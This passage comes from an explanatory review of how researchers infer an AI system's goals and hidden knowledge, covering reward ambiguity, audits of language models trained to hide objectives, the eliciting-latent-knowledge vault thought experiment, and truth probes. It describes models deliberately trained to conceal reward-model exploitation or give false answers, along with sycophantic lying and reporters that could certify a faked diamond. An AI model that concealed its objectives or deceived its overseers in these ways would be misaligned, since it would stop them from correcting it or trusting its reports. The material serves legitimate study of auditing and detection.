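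The agent may also have had a goal besides the one it was given. It always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, but after the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The agent may treat keys as worth having, or it may be reacting to a prompt that explained what keys and doors do. Probing for the key's position couldn't show which explanation is right, because an agent would need to represent the key even to avoid it.

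### Tea, coffee and what behaviour leaves open

More test levels can show whether an agent is seeking the coin or the right-hand end. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no number of tests will remove. They treat an agent as a combination of a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each option, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into a policy *π*, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, *p(R) = π*.

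Suppose an agent always picks tea over coffee. At least three combinations produce this behaviour:

| Reading | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest value |
| Anti-rational, dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest value |
| Habit, no preference | 0 | 0 | Pick tea whatever the values |

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since this is true even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. If the agent switches from tea to coffee when tea costs more than £3, it could be rational and prefer tea only up to that price, anti-rational with the opposite preferences, or following a habit that has an exception for expensive tea.

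Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which of the three readings in the table is right, because all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no combination of the two can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build each reading by adding only a line or two to a program for the policy. For the habit, we add "output this policy whatever the reward". For the rational agent, we give a value of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest. Adding two minus signs to the rational agent's program gives the anti-rational agent.

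The explanation most people would give for someone's behaviour is often longer than one that assumes the person is fully rational. Suppose a customer orders tea when it is listed on the front of the menu and coffee when tea is listed on the back. Most people would say that she prefers tea but sometimes forgets to turn the menu over. The shorter explanation is that she makes no mistakes and her preference depends on where tea is listed. To separate her preference from her mistakes, we need information about what counts as a mistake, which her behaviour doesn't contain.

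Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, flipping the signs of both its reward and its planner would give one almost as simple, in which the customer dislikes everything she seems to like.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

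Even for a perfectly rational agent, behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Let *s* be the state before a step and *s′* the state after it. Let *γ* be the discount, so that a reward one step later counts *γ* times as much. Now choose any function *Φ* that gives each state a number, with 0 for states that end the task, and add this to the reward for every step:

*γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Researchers call this potential shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. For example, suppose a robot can either go to a depot to fetch a parcel or quit at once. At the depot, it can deliver the parcel or wait. In this example, *γ* is 0.5, and *Φ* is 10 at the depot and 0 elsewhere.

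| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the depot | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Quit at once | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Deliver from the depot | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait at the depot for one step | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5 | −5 |

Fetching and delivering is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original reward and 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 under the new one. The totals match because whatever the robot gains by entering a state, it loses when it leaves. Quitting is worth 3 under both rewards, so the robot should fetch the parcel. Once at the depot, it should deliver under both, because waiting only delays a reward of 10 under the original and incurs a penalty of 5 per step under the new one. Yet the original reward suggests that the robot's goal is to deliver parcels, while the new one suggests that its goal is to reach the depot and avoid staying there.

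Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour can leave its reward function undetermined. If an agent always acts optimally, and takes every optimal action some of the time, its policy shows only which actions are best in each state, so any reward function with the same best actions fits. An agent that makes random errors, and makes worse errors less often, reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions show how much better one action is than another.

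Even then, the reward function can change in two ways without affecting behaviour. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B have the same average as 0 for A and 4 for B, so both produce the same behaviour. But if the agent moves to a place where the action always leads to A, the action is worth 4 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any value to actions whose consequences have changed.

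Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how we use the inferred reward function. Any of the compatible reward functions will do for finding the robot's best policy in the same warehouse, but in a warehouse where the doors lead somewhere else, optimizing the wrong one could produce almost any behaviour.

### What internal access adds

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same either way, but reading her algorithm would show whether it estimates her chances from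 the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%.

With internal access, we can also tell a planner from a habit in the tea example. A network that plans might compute a score for each drink and compare them, so changing the score for coffee would change its choice. A network with a fixed habit has no such scores. But suppose the network computes 0.2 for tea and 0.9 for coffee, then picks tea because its number is lower. We can describe these numbers as how much it dislikes each drink, which makes it rational, or as how much it likes them, which makes it anti-rational. Both descriptions fit the same weights. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading Alice's algorithm works only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" means what its name suggests, and the numbers in a trained network have no names.

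Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that the goal may not be fully inside the mouse, because a mouse searching only for something yellow might still reliably find cheese.

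Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. They take this to mean that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can carry out the same task, but they admit that the failure could instead be due to the probes. Raw weights are also harder to interpret than activations, so the experiment doesn't rule out finding goals by other methods.

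### When ordinary assumptions are enough

People attribute goals to one another and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions don't come from observation alone, but they may be good enough in practice. For example, they let people dismiss the hypothesis that the CoinRun agent hates the right-hand end of the level and goes there because it is perfectly anti-rational.

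A better defence of these assumptions is that they help with prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, whereas real observers have seen only some of an agent's behaviour. Suppose we lock the tea in a cupboard and leave the key beside it. We should expect an agent that wants tea and can plan to use the key, and one that only has a habit of reaching for the teapot to get stuck. We could adjust either reading afterwards to fit what happened, but only one would have predicted it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

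The assumptions matter more to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the helper does, under at least one of those functions the result will fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

Arghal and colleagues list conditions under which experiments could identify an agent's goal in principle. The agent must see its whole environment, pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

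### Audits with a planted objective

Researchers can test methods for identifying a model's goals on a model whose objective they planted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

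One of these very specific biases was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such objectives by comparing a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. Its list of affected words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the biases. An auditor can learn from such a list which topics to investigate, but not what the model does with them.

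Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, to make those models describe what they had learned. They added an adapter of this kind to a replica of Marks and colleagues' model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias the researchers had not trained directly, as we would expect if the model had a more general goal. But none of its answers mentioned the objective behind all 52, which was to get high scores from reward models.

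For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
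| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Access to internals helped less than better prompting. On the models easiest to audit, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it slightly. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their adapter on the same benchmark and 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead is between one and six percentage points.

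One case shows how internal access can help. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked the model about AI policy until its bias became clear. Two of the prompting tools did better, each finding it in 15 of 16 runs.

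*Pando* (2026) reports that when models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting did at least as well as any method that used their internals. Access to internals helped only when the method isolated the features the decision depended on.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) searched for three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a brand of mousse cake. The most relevant features were active on phrases that named the objective, such as "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing these features reduced the rate at which the models expressed the objective from 100% to 0%. However, the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, so they already knew when it would appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter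 Finetuning* (2026) avoids this by fine-tuning a model slightly on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if nobody knows what triggers it. The paper does not compare the method with other auditing methods.

In all these audits, the correct answer is the behaviour or objective that the researchers trained for, but a trained agent can end up with a different goal, as CoinRun shows. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models showed the planted behaviours, but most of these, such as always flattering the user, could as easily be habits as goals.

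Goals that arise in ordinary training may also be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the findings carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this with two behaviours. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, the rate was 8% to 10%.

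## How can a match be checked when people cannot see the answer?

Most of the tests described so far used a known answer, such as a planet's true position in a simulator or an objective that researchers had planted. There may also be cases where nobody knows the answer, for example when an AI system proposes a plan too complicated for people to follow. Researchers then have to rely on cases they can label and hope the result carries over to the ones they can't.

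### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents this problem as a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, uses the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

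Some sequences would only make the diamond look safe, for example by replacing it with a fake or letting a thief put a screen in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to work out that this will happen, so the information should be somewhere in its activations.

The obvious way to extract the predictor's information about the diamond is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the answers for simple cases in which they are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these answers perfectly. One is a direct translator, which translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

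| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | A lump of glass | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

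The viewer's belief is a nuisance here, like the redness of a tomato, and the perfect fake is a conflict case. People can pick out a ripe green tomato, but they can't pick out the videos that would fool them. The labels may even favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabel a training case, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

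More labels of the same kind only add cases on which both reporters agree. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider labels from someone who knows more than the viewer, such as a person who operates the vault, tampers with the camera and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, while a viewer thinks of three others, checks for those and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label rules out a reporter that simulates this viewer, but not one that simulates an ideal viewer who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

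AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a reporter could then answer as the best-informed viewer would and fail only in cases that person does not understand. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might also take far more computation than training the predictor did. For example, a network can learn to predict how a protein folds without producing an explanation a biologist could follow.

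Training might also favour the translator for being simpler than the human simulator, but this advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The translator only has to find a few concepts inside the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world. However, the simulator's size depends only on that human model, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator needs 10,000 lines of code. The translator might need 100 lines if the predictor stores the diamond's location in one place, but 50,000 if the predictor tracks fields or atoms that the translator has to assemble into objects. In the second case, a preference for short programs would select the simulator.

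Christiano and colleagues think limiting computation time is more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work, but it has a similar weakness. One version penalises a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, when the finished video becomes available. A thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can determine that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for answering late could say at this point that the diamond is safe.

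These are worst-case arguments, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### When the model has no matching concept

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In an easy case, the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator can then search the points for the diamond and check which of these places it is in.

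Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor whose internal quantities correspond to no human concept, either because they are more detailed or because they are more general. The translator then cannot look up "diamond in the vault" and has to build it from many quantities that individually mean nothing to people. People can test the result with labelled cases only where they already know the answer, and there may always be some interpretation of the predictor's quantities that makes any finite set of answers true.

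Even a correct translation can leave out something important. Suppose the predictor tracks bacteria and its users have never heard of them. In their terms, an infection spreading through a town becomes "several people are ill for no clear reason". This is accurate, but it doesn't tell them that boiling the water would help.

The essay *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural category for both the predictor and people. Otherwise, there might be no natural difference, from a human point of view, between translating the predictor's information and simulating a viewer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about shared hidden variables gives conditions under which two models must have a category in common. A diamond is a good candidate for such a category because it is a solid object whose location affects many observations. "Fair" and "healthy"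 are less obvious candidates.

### Using logic in place of labels

Another approach is to look for truth by its logical properties, which don't depend on what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and saves the language model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", to try to remove the difference between the two words themselves.

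A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, *p⁺* for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two terms:

*consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²*

*confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

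| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The two terms don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used the correct answers to find which choice gave the higher accuracy.

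*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency and confidence terms don't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. If *p⁺ = h* and *p⁻ = 1 − h*, the consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A perfect detector of even letter counts therefore gets the best possible score.

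The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and on average the probes were no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Two simpler methods, which pick out the most prominent difference in the activations without checking logical consistency, also separated the prompts by the added word.

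In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have tracked only whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion. But they expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what those people write. A person's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, so even with further consistency conditions, a probe might still pick out the beliefs of a simulated person, which is the human simulator problem again.

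*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to keep prominent features from distracting CCS. The problem remained in 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on Llama models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for easy questions. On statements by politicians and other public claims, most methods classified political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The researchers also tried training sets that were nearly all correct, and questions with no objective answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only in part.

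### How far truth probes transfer

Probes trained with labels do better, but the improvement depends on what changes between training and testing. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. In Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty is larger than fifty" or "sixty is smaller than fifty" classified Spanish-to-English translations as correct or incorrect with 97% accuracy. The wording classifier got 49%, so shared words can't explain the transfer.

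But when the probe was trained only on "larger than" statements, it was right on 7% of "smaller than" statements in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The 7% result is close to what we would expect if the probe tracked whether the first number was bigger instead of whether the statement was true. Such a probe would be right on every "larger than" statement and wrong on every "smaller than" statement.

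Negation can cause the same reversal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently took true statements for false ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements at an early layer would have seen a nearly perfect score and not discovered that the probe had learned the wrong category.

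Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, which require the model to count as well as recall facts. Probes could read the truth of these statements only in later layers, and they transferred much less well once a question needed a few such steps. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is far too low a standard for relying on a probe.

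A probe can fail on new kinds of questions even when the model has information about which answers are correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims. Across eight models, the AUC was only 0.39 to 0.66. Probes fitted to each of these datasets separately reached 0.61 to 0.96, so the models had readable information about correctness in each dataset, but along different directions. Training on more than one dataset raised Qwen2-7B's scores by 31 points on science and 28 on common sense, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models.

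*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Training on every type at once produced a probe that worked on all of them, so the model has directions that track truth fairly generally. The researchers needed labelled examples of each type to find these directions, and people lack such examples for the perfect fake in the vault. The failure on sycophancy is especially worrying because sycophantic answers follow what a person believes, as the human simulator's answers do.

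### Models trained to answer wrongly

To test whether a probe can recover the truth when a model's answers are false, researchers can train a model to give false answers to questions they can check. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". For sums, the mistake was to add one to the answer's first digit, so when the prompt contained "Bob", the model learned to call "13 + 24 = 47" true and "13 + 24 = 37" false.

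In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice's name, and applied it to the hardest quarter, all with Bob's. For sums, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. On Alice's questions the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the training labels were ambiguous in much the same way as those in the vault. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would fail on Bob's questions.

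Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one the method recovered:

*share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

A probe trained on Bob's false labels averaged 0.53, which set the floor, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" versions of a question, reached 0.79 and so recovered about three-quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when only the name changed and the questions were no harder. On two of the tasks, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the percentage recovered to mean much. On the others, it ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. The results also depended on the layer, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers.

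CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This removes much of its appeal, because a method that needs no labels ought to benefit from the extra questions.

These experiments show that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy questions can often find it. But people knew the answers even to the hard questions, so the test can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's output, but not from one that tracks what a well-informed person would believe. The researchers also produced the false answers with fine-tuning that changes few of a model's weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

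Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word by prompting the model and by examining its activations. This was easier than the vault problem because they knew they were looking for a single word and could recognise it.

### Can a finite set of labels be enough?

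Alignment researchers have also debated whether any automatic method could use a finite set of easy cases to guarantee a trustworthy translation. One argument against this supposes that such a method exists and derives a strange consequence. The method must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people cannot label.

If both conditions hold, we can add the new case to the labelled set and run the method again to get another. As long as we can keep finding predictors that contain the necessary information, repeating this could in principle extend a human concept to every case, including ones so unfamiliar that people would have to revise the concept.

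How people revise a concept depends on what they care about. Suppose a plan would turn a diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. Most owners wouldn't mind, and would say that the diamond is still in the vault. If a surgical robot did the same to a dog, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. To classify the diamond as "still there" but not the dog as "healthy", the method would need information about what people value in diamonds and dogs. The labels recorded plain facts about ordinary cases, so it is hard to see where that information would come from. A method that could recognize when to decline to answer would need the same information.

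This is not a proof, and critics have attacked several of its steps. One objection is that the process might never reach difficult cases. For example, a method for deciding whether an essay is about astrology could learn that adding a blank space at the end makes no difference. It would then be able to classify endless new versions of the same essays, each with one more space, but no difficult essays.

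Others object that repeating the method can't create information, so it won't help with a hard case unless the labels already determine the answer. Defenders of the argument agree, and say this is why the two conditions look impossible to meet together. They allow that the labels might contain more information than they seem to, in which case each round would only extract information the labels already held.

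The demand for perfect safety may also be too strict. If each round had a 99% chance of adding only correct labels, independently of the others, the chance of no mistake in 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a method with a small error rate could be useful for a few rounds beyond the labelled cases without being reliable for all the rounds. People learn concepts from one another with only a few examples, and often have good reason to trust that they mean the same thing. Ordinary machine learning also extends categories such as "cat" to new pictures without any guarantee against mistakes.

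The most practical reply is that a reporter could answer "unclear" whenever a plan does something as odd as reversing a diamond's atoms, and the system could carry out only plans that get a definite "yes". This would protect the diamond if the reporter could recognise the odd cases. Defenders of the argument doubt that it could, because turning a dog into its mirror image would kill it and moving it across the room would not, even though both are simple geometric changes.

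## Can one network fit several incompatible descriptions?

The two reporters in the vault problem fit the same labels because people could label only some of the cases. Even when a network is small enough for researchers to check every input, read every activation and try every edit, more than one description of what it computes may fit.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, *A* and *B*, each on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. Two formulas for it are "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". The table includes the intermediate steps of both formulas.

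| Inputs *A*, *B* | *A* or *B* | Both on | *A* without *B* | *B* without *A* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "not both" formula outputs 1 if "*A* or *B*" is 1 and "both on" is 0. The "one without the other" formula outputs 1 if "*A* without *B*" or "*B* without *A*" is 1, so it has no category for both inputs being on.

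The formulas agree in all four cases, so we can't tell from a network's outputs which one it uses. We might be able to tell by changing its internal state. If the network has an internal state for "both on", switching that state on while only *A* is on should change the output from 1 to 0.

### Every description of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then searched it exhaustively in two ways. In one search, they started from the network and looked for every circuit, meaning a part that still computes the function without the rest. They then listed every consistent way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or".

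The other search started from a formula, and the researchers tried two on this network. For each formula, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and tested each proposed match by swapping activations between runs.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive-or perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Readings of all circuits together | 45,543 |
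| Perfect placements of the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas fitted perfectly, each in more than one place.

The paper gives more detail for another network trained on the same function. One neuron's activation in that network is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when only one is on, and highest when neither is. The neuron detects "not both on" if the cutoff is −0.003 and "neither on" if it is 0.321. One of the circuits containing this neuron has 24 consistent readings, 12 for each cutoff.

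Swapping activations gave a clearer result, with only four of 56 formulas for exclusive-or fitting this network. All four include "both on" or its opposite, always in the same neuron, and none is the "one without the other" formula. Two of the four are arguably the same description, since they use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the raw counts exaggerate the number of different descriptions. Causal tests can rule out most candidates, even if several remain.

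When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

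The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers had only three neurons each before the output, yet they contained 3,209 valid circuits. No one can count all the valid circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to the models people use.

### Scoring a description by swaps

To test a description by swapping, researchers need a rule for matching parts of an activation to the variables of the proposed algorithm. This rule, the alignment map *φ*, rewrites an activation as another list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for those variables. The map must be reversible so that researchers can edit the new list and convert it back into an activation.

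Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the test, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, apply *φ* and save the entry for one variable.
2. Run the network on a "base" input, apply *φ* and replace the same entry with the saved one.
3. Convert the edited list back with *φ⁻¹* and let the remaining layers compute the output.
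4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The score is called interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

*IIA = swaps after which the two outputs agree / all swaps tested*

The paper illustrates this with a network that computes "*x₁* and *x₂*" using two hidden neurons:

*h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂*

*h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂*

The output is "on" if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores *x₁* in one variable and *x₂* in another, then checks whether both are 1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the variable for *x₁*. The algorithm now has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so its output is "on". The network's output depends on the alignment map:

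| Alignment map | Entries after the swap | *h₁*, *h₂* after converting back | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is one variable | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | Off |
| Rotate the activation by 20° first | 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | On |

There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. If each neuron counts as one variable, only this pair fails, so the IIA for *x₁* is 15/16, or 0.94. The network does implement the algorithm, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, which spreads the algorithm over both neurons. When the map undoes this rotation, the IIA is 1.

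In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training, adjusting *φ* in small steps until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They tested this on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A rotation gave an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results. This is strong evidence if *φ* can only rotate activations. But *φ* is trained on the algorithm's answers, so a more powerful map could learn to produce those answers itself.

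### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can always happen if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all texts and all digital images of a given size can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
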